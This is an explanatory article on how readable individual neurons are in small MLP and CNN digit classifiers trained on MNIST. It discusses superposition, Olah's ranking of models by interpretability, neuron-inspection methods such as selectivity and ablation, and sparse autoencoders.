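# Neuron interpretability in small MLPs and CNNs trained on MNIST-scale classification

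## Small digit classifiers and the claim that their neurons are hard to read

A digit classifier takes a small picture of a handwritten digit and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Neural networks have done this well since the 1990s, and the task is now a standard first exercise in machine learning. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and researchers who have looked inside digit classifiers report that their internal units are harder to understand than those of InceptionV1, a far larger network that Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. This is surprising because many digit classifiers have only a few hundred units, few enough for a patient researcher to examine them all.

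The usual data set is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). They come from two older collections, one written by US Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. Each digit fits in a 20 by 20 pixel box and is centred by its centre of mass in a 28 by 28 grid, so each image has 784 grey levels and strokes tend to fall in the same places across images. Fashion-MNIST, a later substitute in the same format, shows items of clothing.

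### The two kinds of network

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer ignores the fact that the pixels form a picture. It treats the image as a column x of 784 numbers and computes

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

y = softmax(Vh + c)

The matrix W has one row of 784 weights for each hidden unit, and b has one constant for each. A hidden unit multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and its constant, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The second line does a similar sum over the hidden units to get ten scores z, one per digit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: y_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). With 300 hidden units, the network has 238,510 adjustable numbers, which training changes in small steps to raise the probability of the correct digit.

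A convolutional neural network (CNN) uses the layout of the picture by applying the same small filter at every position. The tutorial *TensorFlow Layers* builds one for MNIST that starts with 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, each followed by a ReLU. A pooling step then shrinks the result by summarising each small patch, and later layers lead to the same softmax over ten digits. Each filter in the first layer has only 25 weights and a constant. A filter's outputs at all positions form one channel, which is treated here as one neuron, like a hidden unit of the MLP. In both networks, "neuron" means the value after the ReLU.

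Hidden layers make digit classifiers more accurate. In the results that LeCun and colleagues collected, a classifier with no hidden layer gets 12.0% of the test images wrong. One hidden layer of 300 units lowers the error to 4.7%, and one of 800 units with a better training objective lowers it to 1.6%. LeNet-5, a CNN from 1998, gets 0.95% wrong. But adding a hidden layer also removes the property that makes the simplest classifier so easy to read.

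### Reading a classifier with no hidden layer

Without the hidden layer, the model is y = softmax(Wx + b), where W has only ten rows. The score for digit k is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias, z_k = Σ_j W_kj x_j + b_k. *MNIST for ML beginners*, an R version of a TensorFlow tutorial, describes ink on a pixel as evidence for the digit if the pixel's weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative.

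Row k has one weight per pixel, so it can be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture, coloured blue where ink counts for the digit and red where it counts against. The picture for 0 is red in the middle, because ink there would fill the hole in a 0. The entire model is ten such pictures and ten constants, 7,850 numbers in all, so there is no further mechanism to discover. The tutorial's version classifies about 92% of the test images correctly.

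Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same picture to all ten rows would leave every probability unchanged. To see why the model scores 3 above 8 for some image, one has to subtract the 8 picture from the 3 picture. The result is still a picture, and it applies to every image.

Even here, making a model easier to read can reduce its accuracy. Mensch, in *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, fitted a linear classifier to 5,000 digits with a penalty that drives weights to zero. About three quarters of the weights became zero, which leaves fewer pixels to interpret, but accuracy was only 82.5%, well below that of less heavily pruned linear models. Linear classifiers are also limited because they have only one template per category, so they cannot capture several distinct ways in which a category appears (Johnson, 2019, lecture slides). A 7 with a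 bar through its stem and a 7 without one have to share a template.

A hidden layer solves that problem because different neurons can respond to different ways of drawing a 7. Each hidden neuron also has its own row of 784 weights, so a researcher can print 300 pictures instead of ten. But a neuron's picture is no longer enough to tell what the neuron contributes. Its effect on digit k is V_ki h_i, its activation times one of its ten outgoing weights, and other neurons may reinforce or cancel that effect.

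Without the ReLU, the two layers would multiply out to a single matrix VW with ten rows, which could again be read as ten pictures. Because of the ReLU, the ten pictures depend on the input. Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on image x and a 0 for each inactive one. The scores are then V D(x)(Wx + b) + c, and the effective pictures are the rows of V D(x) W. A more slanted version of the same digit can activate a different set of neurons and so give different pictures. In principle, 300 neurons allow 2^300 such sets, although 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them. That is still too many sets of pictures for a person to read, so the natural alternative is to read the neurons themselves, in the hope that each one stands for something a person can name.

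### Features, neurons and superposition

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on InceptionV1. It defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, in practice a property that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It models features as directions. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, adds the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour connected with that property. In a digit classifier, plausible candidates would be a closed loop in the upper half of the image or a horizontal stroke along the top.

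A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. A neuron can be active for several classes and still be monosemantic if those classes share the feature. For example, a neuron that responds to closed loops will be active for 0, 6, 8 and 9, which are four of the ten classes. *Zoom In* describes a similar neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way, which its glossary calls "multifaceted" rather than polysemantic. Telling the two apart takes judgement, probably more for pen strokes than for dogs. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms, so a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things might be responding to one property that nobody has a word for.

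A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, read as a small algorithm.

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer of n neurons has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and reading one of them picks up some interference from the rest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The first is read back as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are present, because h is then zero and both look absent.

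That failure has probability p². If each feature appears in one input out of twenty, the scheme goes wrong once in 400 inputs; if each appears in half of all inputs, it goes wrong once in four. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to f₁ and always guess that f₂ is absent, which is wrong with probability p. Counting squared errors over both features, sharing costs 2p² and not sharing costs p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. The advantage is large for sparse features, meaning those absent from most inputs, and it disappears for frequent ones. (Theorists call the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives its capacity.)

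The ReLU in the readout also matters. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A researcher testing such a layer with a linear probe might wrongly conclude that it represents neither feature well.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but because the directions are perpendicular, a rotation separates the features perfectly. A digit classifier with several hundred neurons might well have fewer features than neurons, in which case unreadable neurons could come from this kind of misalignment rather than a shortage of neurons.

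### What "Zoom In" claimed

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in the online journal Distill, and all six of its authors worked at OpenAI. It makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues present as deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
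3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

The support for these claims is uneven. For the first, the essay gives seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. One is feature visualisation, which adjusts an input image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. For these neurons, the resulting images are full of curves. Another comes from rotating photographs that activate a curve neuron. As a photograph turns, that neuron's response fades and the neuron for the next orientation starts to respond. The team also set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it works, and the result closely mimicked the original.

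To support the second claim, the essay describes several circuits. In one, a car neuron takes input from wheel detectors towards the bottom of its convolutional window and from car-window detectors towards the top. The third claim, universality, has much less evidence. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and a few other low-level features in AlexNet, VGG19 and some other networks for photographs, and they call this evidence anecdotal. None of their examples involves digits. Universality is meant to hold across tasks, so a digit classifier with no recognisable features would count against its strongest form.

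The essay also acknowledges that some neurons do not respond to a single feature. One example is 4e:55, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Feature visualisation shows whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle resemblance between a cat's face and a car's grille.

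Neurons with several meanings cause the most trouble when we try to interpret the weights. A positive weight from a pure wheel neuron to a pure car neuron means that wheels are evidence for cars. But suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings through a weight w. We can write the first neuron's activation as a sum of five parts, a₁ to a₅, one for each thing that can activate it. The second neuron then receives wa₁ + wa₂ + … + wa₅, and any of this input can count towards any of its five meanings. The same weight therefore covers 25 possible connections between meanings. Perhaps w is positive because cat faces in the first layer are good evidence for cats in the second, and the link from car fronts to cats is a side effect that some other neuron cancels. We can't tell from w which of the 25 connections are useful.

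InceptionV1 seems to create some of these mixtures from pure neurons, which respond to a single feature. The car neuron just described is pure, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues introduced the term superposition for this in the essay, and suggested that it saves neurons with little drawback as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

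In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". By the same estimate, they understood about 80% of early vision, the layers nearest the input. Those layers hold only around a thousand neurons, so the share for the rest of the network was probably closer to a quarter. Olah also wrote in the slides that no human being understands any non-trivial neural network. When people call InceptionV1 readable, they mean that many of its neurons have convincing descriptions and that a minority of the network has been studied closely.

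### Olah's ranking of models

The idea that smaller networks might have less readable neurons circulated informally before *Zoom In*. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reproduces a graph Olah liked to use, which plots a model's interpretability against its strength. The curve starts high, with models like linear regression, then falls into a dip. It climbs again as models approach human performance, and finally drops as their concepts become alien to people. The dip became known as the "Valley of Confused Abstractions".

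Some time later a forum post with the title *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* asked whether the graph held for language models, and Olah replied. He asked people not to take the graph too seriously, since he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. But he did think there was some kind of empirical trend, and he gave examples, which run in order of model strength:

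- A classifier for MNIST with no hidden layer is easy to understand.
- A classifier for MNIST with a single hidden layer is very hard to understand.
- Large CNNs for MNIST or CIFAR (small colour photographs, in ten classes in the common version) are perhaps slightly easier, and sometimes have nice filters.
- AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep CNNs famous, is noticeably more interpretable, with quite a few neurons that a person can make sense of.
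- InceptionV1 is noticeably more interpretable still.

This ranking is the claim under examination. Olah himself labelled the observations qualitative, "not rigorous" and "not systematic", and he gave no counts of neurons and no criterion for calling one interpretable. A good deal also changes at once between the second item and the last. InceptionV1 is deeper and wider than an MNIST network, it is convolutional, and it learned from photographs of a thousand kinds of thing. Even if the ranking is right, it cannot show which of these differences is responsible. (A group at Anthropic has also tried to explain MNIST networks, using sparse dictionaries.)

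Olah offered several possible explanations:

- **Modelling limitations.** Weak models cannot express the right abstractions, so they fall back on a mixture of bad heuristics that is more complicated than the right answer would be.
- **Overfitting.** The cause lies in the data: ImageNet, the photograph collection behind AlexNet and InceptionV1, is harder than MNIST, so its models overfit less severely and end up with more interpretable features.
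- **Superposition.** For some reason the later models have less of it.
- **Overfitting that leads to superposition.** Features that pick out very specific training cases are very sparse, which makes them ideal for packing together.
- **Peculiarities of vision.** The pattern may hold only for image models, or only for the ones Olah happened to study.

He suspected a mix of quite a few of these, and added that other combinations were possible, such as weak models whose odd heuristics lead to more superposition. The last item on the list has some outside support. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose exchange with the post's author had prompted the question, pointed out that very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, had turned out to be fairly easy to interpret. He also said that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely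 unlike images".

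## Inspecting individual neurons in trained classifiers

Olah's ranking is based on people inspecting neurons, which they can do in several ways. A researcher can display a neuron's incoming weights, collect the images that activate it most, construct an image that activates it even more, average its activation over the images of each digit, or remove it and see which predictions change. These methods can give quite different impressions of the same neuron, so someone may find a neuron unreadable because of the method they used.

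A hypothetical neuron has a mean activation of 2.0 on 3s, 1.8 on 5s, 1.6 on 8s and 0.2 on each of the other digits. It may detect the lower-right curve that 3, 5 and 8 share, in which case it is monosemantic. Or it may respond to three unrelated features, one in each digit, such as the upper-left corner of a 5.

### Weight pictures

A first-layer neuron in an MLP computes w·x + b before the ReLU, so its weights w and bias b fully determine its output for any input. The weights can be displayed as an image, but that image can be hard to interpret for reasons that have little to do with what the neuron does.

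Pixels near the border are blank in nearly every MNIST image. A weight on a pixel that is always blank gets no training signal, so it keeps its random initial value unless training penalises large weights. These weights form a speckled frame when a neuron's weights are plotted as an image. Weights near the centre can also look noisy with little effect on the neuron's activations. If a pattern of weights u satisfies u·x = 0 for every image x in the data, then adding u to a neuron's weights w doesn't change its activations on those images. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke tend to have ink together, so a pattern that alternates between plus and minus from one pixel to the next nearly satisfies this condition. Two neurons can therefore behave almost identically on digits even though the weights of one look clean and those of the other look noisy.

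One remedy is to average the training images, weighting each by the neuron's activation on it, and then subtract the ordinary average image. The result depends only on the activations, so the noise disappears. But it also includes any stroke that often occurs with the one that activates the neuron. For the invented neuron, it would be a blurred mixture of 3, 5 and 8, whichever account of the neuron is right.

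No single image can show how a neuron in an MLP's second hidden layer depends on the pixels, because that dependence changes with which first-layer neurons are active. A CNN's first-layer filters are easier to inspect because they are small and may look like an edge or a short line, but inspecting them reveals very little about later layers.

### Strongest examples, and the comparison with random directions

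For a neuron in any layer, a researcher can run the test images through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top few, but these may be unrepresentative. Suppose there are 1,000 test images of each digit, and the invented neuron's activations on 3s, 5s and 8s each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The nine strongest images would then contain, on average, six or seven 3s, two 5s and half an 8. More often than not they would include no 8, and a researcher would probably label the neuron a slightly noisy detector of 3s.

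In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested whether single neurons deserve special attention by comparing them with random directions. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x, then neuron i's activation is the inner product ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The team collected the images that gave the highest values, then replaced e_i with a random direction v, which mixes all the neurons in the layer, and did the same again. One of their experiments used a CNN for MNIST, so the comparison applies directly to small digit classifiers.

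The images for each neuron had something in common. The team described one neuron as sensitive to a round stroke in the lower part of the image and another as sensitive to a straight diagonal stroke. But the images for random directions were just as coherent, and one direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that individual neurons were no better than random directions for this kind of inspection.

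One neuron was described as responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke, both of which appear in a 9. A random direction was described as responding to an upper straight stroke or a lower round stroke, both of which appear in a 5. The pictures alone do not show whether these are two separate features, which would make the neuron polysemantic, or two parts of one digit.

The result may mean that the neurons in that network were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them, or that almost any direction looks meaningful when judged by the images that activate it most strongly. MNIST contains many similar drawings of each digit, so the top few images for an arbitrary direction will often resemble one another. Because the experiment relied on people's impressions of small sets of images, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual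 Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites contrary evidence from earlier work on larger networks that process photographs, where the directions of single neurons matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation uses optimisation instead of searching through existing images. Nanda explains in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that this works because pixel values vary continuously, so one can follow the gradient of the activation.

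For a first-layer neuron in an MLP, optimizing an input image to maximize activation reveals nothing beyond what a picture of the weights already shows. The gradient of w·x + b with respect to the pixels is w, whatever the starting image. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the best image has 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere, so it is a black-and-white version of the weight picture, including its speckles. If the neuron responds to three unrelated patterns, the image shows pieces of all three on top of one another.

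Activation maximisation can reveal something new about neurons in deeper layers, but the result depends on where the optimisation starts. A single run may find one feature that a polysemantic neuron responds to and miss the others. It may also find an image unlike any digit, which shows how the neuron behaves on inputs it will never receive. Researchers usually add terms to the objective that keep the image smooth or make several images differ from one another, and these terms produce some of what they see.

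### Mean activation per class

All these methods leave the researcher to judge what a set of pictures has in common. Class averages at least produce a number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

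For the invented neuron, μ_max is 2.0, and the mean activation across the other nine digits is (1.8 + 1.6 + 7 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.53. Its selectivity is therefore (2.0 − 0.53) / (2.0 + 0.53), or about 0.58. This value is the same whether the neuron detects one curve or responds to three different features, because the calculation uses only class averages, which are identical in both cases. A third neuron, with a mean activation of 2.0 on 3s and 0.53 on every other digit, also has a selectivity of 0.58.

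Other values of the index are no easier to interpret. A perfect detector of closed loops, equally active on 0, 6, 8 and 9 and inactive on the other digits, scores only 0.5. A neuron that responds to two unrelated strokes scores 1 if both strokes occur only in 7s. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low, and they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which takes such information into account. They also state that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

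Class averages also hide variation within a class. A mean activation of 0.2 on 7s could come from a weak response to every 7, or from an activation of 2.0 on one 7 in ten, perhaps those with a bar through the stem. In the second case, the neuron has a further meaning that is easy to mistake for background noise in the class average.

### Telling one shared stroke from three meanings

A better way to test whether the neuron detects the curve shared by 3s, 5s and 8s is to check which pixels activate it. This is easy in the first hidden layer of an MLP, because pixel j contributes exactly w_j x_j to the neuron's value before the ReLU. One can average these contributions separately for each digit and display the three averages as maps. If the neuron detects the shared curve, most of the positive contribution should come from the lower right in all three maps. If it responds to a different feature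 in each digit, the positive contributions should come from different regions.

Identifying what a deeper neuron detects requires an intervention, such as erasing the lower-right curve from 3s, 5s and 8s and recording how far the activation falls. Erasing a similar amount of ink elsewhere provides a comparison. If the neuron detects the curve, erasing it should lower the activation on all three digits towards 0.2. If the neuron responds to 5s because of their upper-left corner, its activation on 5s should hardly change. One can also add the curve to digits that lack it, such as 1s, and see whether the neuron becomes active.

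Recording the neuron's value before the ReLU is useful in these experiments. If that value is only slightly above zero, erasing almost any ink that raises it will bring the neuron's output to zero, so a stroke can look essential when it contributed little. Edited digits may also be unlike the training data, which is a reason to test both erasing and adding ink.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tested whether individual neurons in ResNet-50, a large CNN for photographs, respond to several distinct concepts. They took the 50 image patches that activated a neuron most, represented each patch with CLIP (a model that relates images to text), and sorted the patches into two to five clusters. Their index is high when the clusters are well separated, match the class labels and correspond to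 clearly different descriptions. They then replaced the patch of an image where the neuron's activation peaked. Replacement patches that matched one of the neuron's clusters raised its activation more than random patches and other controls did.

The index would be risky to use on digits. Patches of the same curve cut from 3s, 5s and 8s would include bits of neighbouring strokes, so they might well form three clusters that match the labels, making a simple stroke detector look polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar also seem to make a mistake in calibrating the separation of the clusters. To estimate how much separation would arise by chance, they rotate all the patch representations together, but this leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so it should leave the clusters unchanged too. The patch replacements do not rely on that calibration and are the part most worth copying for digits.

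### Ablation

A neuron can respond to a pattern in the input without affecting the network's prediction. Ablation tests for an effect by fixing the neuron's value and measuring the change in performance. In a network with one hidden layer, setting neuron i to zero removes its contribution V_ki h_i from the score for digit k. Whether this changes the prediction depends on how close the competing scores were.

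The choice of fixed value matters. The invented neuron could be set to its overall mean of 0.68 instead of zero. This makes the average squared change smaller but raises the neuron's value on the seven digits where it is normally almost inactive. Morcos and colleagues compared the two choices on a CNN for CIFAR-10 and found that setting neurons to the mean did considerably more damage, so they used zero throughout.

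They then asked whether class-selective neurons are more important than others. For MNIST, they trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each for 640 epochs, much longer than the task requires. They removed one neuron at a time and compared the increase in test loss with the neuron's selectivity. The rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. Removing a highly selective neuron often made very little difference to the loss.

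Later papers often summarise this work as showing that selectivity is unrelated or negatively related to performance. The negative result comes from the CIFAR-10 network, not from MNIST. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective neurons was no more harmful than removing others.

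Redundancy could explain the weak result for MNIST. If several neurons detect the same curve, the network can lose any one of them with little harm, even if the curve is useful. Other experiments in the same paper suggest that MNIST networks have more neurons than they need. Morcos and colleagues removed increasing numbers of neurons from MLPs and found that networks trained on correct labels kept their accuracy for longer than networks that had to memorise shuffled labels. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that redundancy can make the results of removing single neurons misleading, and notes that other researchers concluded from removing many at once that selectivity was beneficial.

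Another limitation, explained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), is that removing a neuron from a finished network shows its effect only after the rest of the network has learned to rely on it. A network trained without the neuron might have performed well anyway. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that discourages or encourages class selectivity, to compare networks trained with different amounts of it. In their follow-up work, more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less made them more robust to natural corruptions of the images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important during the first epochs, which an experiment on the finished network could easily miss.

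None of this shows that readable neurons are unimportant, because class selectivity is a poor measure of readability. A neuron that cleanly detects a stroke can be active for half the digits. *Selectivity considered harmful* mentions a study of CNNs by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for the orientation of a line or edge did more damage than removing less selective ones. Orientation is much closer than digit class to the kind of feature one would hope to find in an MNIST network.

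Recording a neuron's effect on each output separately is more informative. The invented neuron could be active on 8s and still lower the score for 8, while other neurons raise it enough to compensate. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and Liu, 2026) analyses contributions of this kind in standard image classifiers and finds causal structure that activations alone do not reveal. In an MLP with one hidden layer, each contribution takes a single multiplication, so this analysis would be easy to add to any study of MNIST neurons.

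### Recent measurements in small networks

Quantifying the claim that digit classifiers have unreadable neurons would require training many small networks, testing every neuron for unrelated meanings, and reporting the fraction that have them. Recent papers cover parts of this, mostly on other tasks.

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) turn each MNIST image into a code, with a 1 for every neuron whose input reaches its threshold and a 0 for every other neuron. For each digit, they collect the codes that its training images produce and look for polynomial equations that hold for exactly those codes. According to their main theorem, the network assigns an image to a class if and only if the image's code satisfies the equations for that class.

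This works for the small XOR example, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, because the code includes the inputs and so determines the answer. The extension to other networks starts from the first hidden layer, and the theorem then needs an extra assumption. Two images can activate the same set of neurons to different degrees and get different labels, because a ReLU network's scores can vary with the pixels even when the set of active neurons stays the same. The codes also omit how strongly each neuron activates. An activation of 0.2 counts the same as one of 2.0, so the hypothetical neuron could be "on" for all ten digits.

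*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) studies networks small enough to check completely. Each network assigns a point in the plane to one of four quadrants. The researchers built two versions by hand. One has four first-layer neurons, which detect x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0. The other has three, each of which mixes the two coordinates. The researchers then trained a network of each size on two million random points. In the trained network with four first-layer neurons, two neurons each depend mainly on one coordinate and two mix both. In the trained network with three, two each depend mainly on one coordinate and the third mixes both.

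The larger network had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but training still produced neurons that mixed features. A shortage of neurons therefore does not explain every mixed neuron. Only one network of each size was trained, so the difference between two clean neurons out of four and two out of three is not evidence that size had an effect.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, found clean neurons in a much wider network. Their synthetic data form 25 clusters, and a different input coordinate determines the answer in each cluster. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and first checked whether each neuron's weights lined up with the coordinates relevant to a single cluster. For the neurons that passed, they calculated a monosemanticity score:

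M = (mean squared activation on the neuron's own cluster) / (sum of its mean squared activations on all clusters)

With ReLU, about 3,900 neurons were active enough to matter, and 16% of those aligned with one cluster. About two thirds of the aligned neurons had a score above one half, so roughly one active neuron in ten was monosemantic by these criteria. With GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, only about 430 neurons were active, but 78% of them aligned with a cluster, and a little under half of those scored above one half. The choice of nonlinearity therefore has a large effect on the number of monosemantic neurons, and it is another difference between networks in informal comparisons.

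Shared strokes are a problem again when the score is applied to digits. If we treat each digit as a cluster and suppose that the invented neuron's activation is constant within a digit, its score is 2.0² / (2.0² + 1.8² + 1.6² + 7 × 0.2²), or about 0.40. The neuron would fail the test even if it detected the lower-right curve perfectly. The score suits data in which each cluster has its own predictive direction, which is not the case for digits.

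### Do larger vision models have more readable neurons?

The ranking also compares models. A large experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict the behaviour of neurons in nine vision models. These ranged in size from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.

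In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. The images were either real photographs or generated by feature visualisation. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs activated the neuron more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The team recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 neurons. Of those responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

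With real photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and results differed very little between models. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Feature visualisations helped less than real photographs for every model. The team found no practically relevant difference between any of the models, including ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. The comparison between those two bears on the idea that neurons are hard to interpret because layers are too narrow.

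The scores also depended heavily on using extreme images. In the standard task, the two new photographs came from the top and bottom of the neuron's activation range. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it dropped almost to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a neuron most strongly but knew much less about its ordinary behaviour. In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* shows that the score ranks the models in the same order.

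This experiment is better evidence than anyone's impressions, but it covers larger models, starting at InceptionV1, where Olah's examples stop. The smallest model tested is about 28 times the size of an MNIST network with 300 hidden units, and AlexNet was not included. The results are evidence against neurons becoming steadily more readable as vision models grow past InceptionV1, but they don't show whether readability rises before that point.

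The same experiment would need some care on an MNIST network. For the invented neuron, the nine strong references would mostly be 3s, and the choice might be between a 3 and a 1. Anyone could choose correctly without knowing whether the neuron detects a curve or has three meanings. The task measures how predictable a neuron is, and a polysemantic neuron can be predictable if the references happen to show all its meanings. A fairer version for digits would offer two images of the same class, such as two 5s with different activations, so that recognising the digit would not be enough.

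### Small models that are easy to read

Nanda bases his objection to the ranking on models that do not process images. If small networks have confused neurons because they are small, small networks for language and arithmetic should have them too. Besides the tiny transformers, his examples in *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* include a tiny modular addition model, which he found very clean.

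Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by some fixed n, as on a clock. The network can represent each number as an angle, so that a becomes 2πka/n for some whole number k, called the frequency. The identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

lets it combine the two angles into the angle for a + b. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is the right remainder. With one frequency, the right answer may barely win. If n is 113 and k is 1, the correct c scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.998. Adding up the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that does well at one frequency usually does badly at another.

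According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in both the weights and the activations of transformers with one hidden layer. The paper extends the analysis to other architectures and argues that the number of features a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of n. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite several studies in which individual neurons in modular arithmetic networks specialise in different frequencies.

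This is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on size alone. Nanda guesses that discrete inputs suit clean, logical algorithms, whereas an image model must first use many of its parameters to turn continuous pixel values into meaningful features. He adds that he may be reading too much into a few cases. In *200 COP in MI*, he warns that image models are outside his expertise and lists other differences between InceptionV1 and language models, including that InceptionV1 has no attention heads and classifies its inputs instead of generating text.

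Literal discreteness of the input is probably not what makes neurons readable. Most MNIST pixels are already close to fully black or fully white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would make the input discrete and leave the digits easy to recognise, but it would be surprising if that made the neurons readable. Continuous inputs don't rule out clean neurons either, since Abedsoltan and colleagues found plenty of them with continuous data.

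The second half of Nanda's suggestion is more convincing. In modular addition, the input 7 always means seven, but a single pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it, which determine whether its ink belongs to a loop or a straight stroke. An MLP with one hidden layer must get from pixels to evidence about digits in a single step, so it may never form the intermediate features that a person would look for. Modular addition also has an exact rule and well-known mathematics to describe it, which let Nanda recognise the network's solution. Nobody has an equally exact rule for what makes a handwritten 5 a 5, and a network could be using a fairly simple one that people fail to recognise.

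## Sparse dictionaries fitted to the activations of digit classifiers

Inspecting neurons one at a time works well only if the network's features line up with its neurons. Otherwise, a researcher has to find the features' directions before interpreting them. Szegedy's team looked at random directions, but a random direction in a layer of several hundred neurons is very unlikely to coincide with a feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for better directions using only the layer's activations.

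### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first step is to run many images through a finished classifier and record the activations of one hidden layer, which gives a list h of N numbers for each image. The SAE is a separate small network that takes in h and returns an approximate copy, h′. In between it has D entries, usually several times as many as the layer has neurons:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

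Each entry has an activation z_i, which changes from image to image, and a direction d_i, which stays the same. The directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts W_enc, b and the directions to lower the loss

L = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_D)

The loss adds a squared error, which falls as the dictionary reconstructs the activations more accurately, to a penalty on the total activation of the dictionary entries. It is therefore lowest when a few entries account for most of the reconstruction for each image.

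Without the penalty, an SAE could reproduce h perfectly with N entries that each copy one neuron, because activations after a ReLU are never negative. With the penalty, training can find a direction that belongs to no single neuron. For example, if a two-neuron layer has a feature at 45 degrees to both neurons, a feature strength of 1 appears as an activation of 0.71 in each. Copying the neurons takes two entries with a total activation of 1.41. One entry along the diagonal gives the same h with a total activation of 1, so its penalty is lower.

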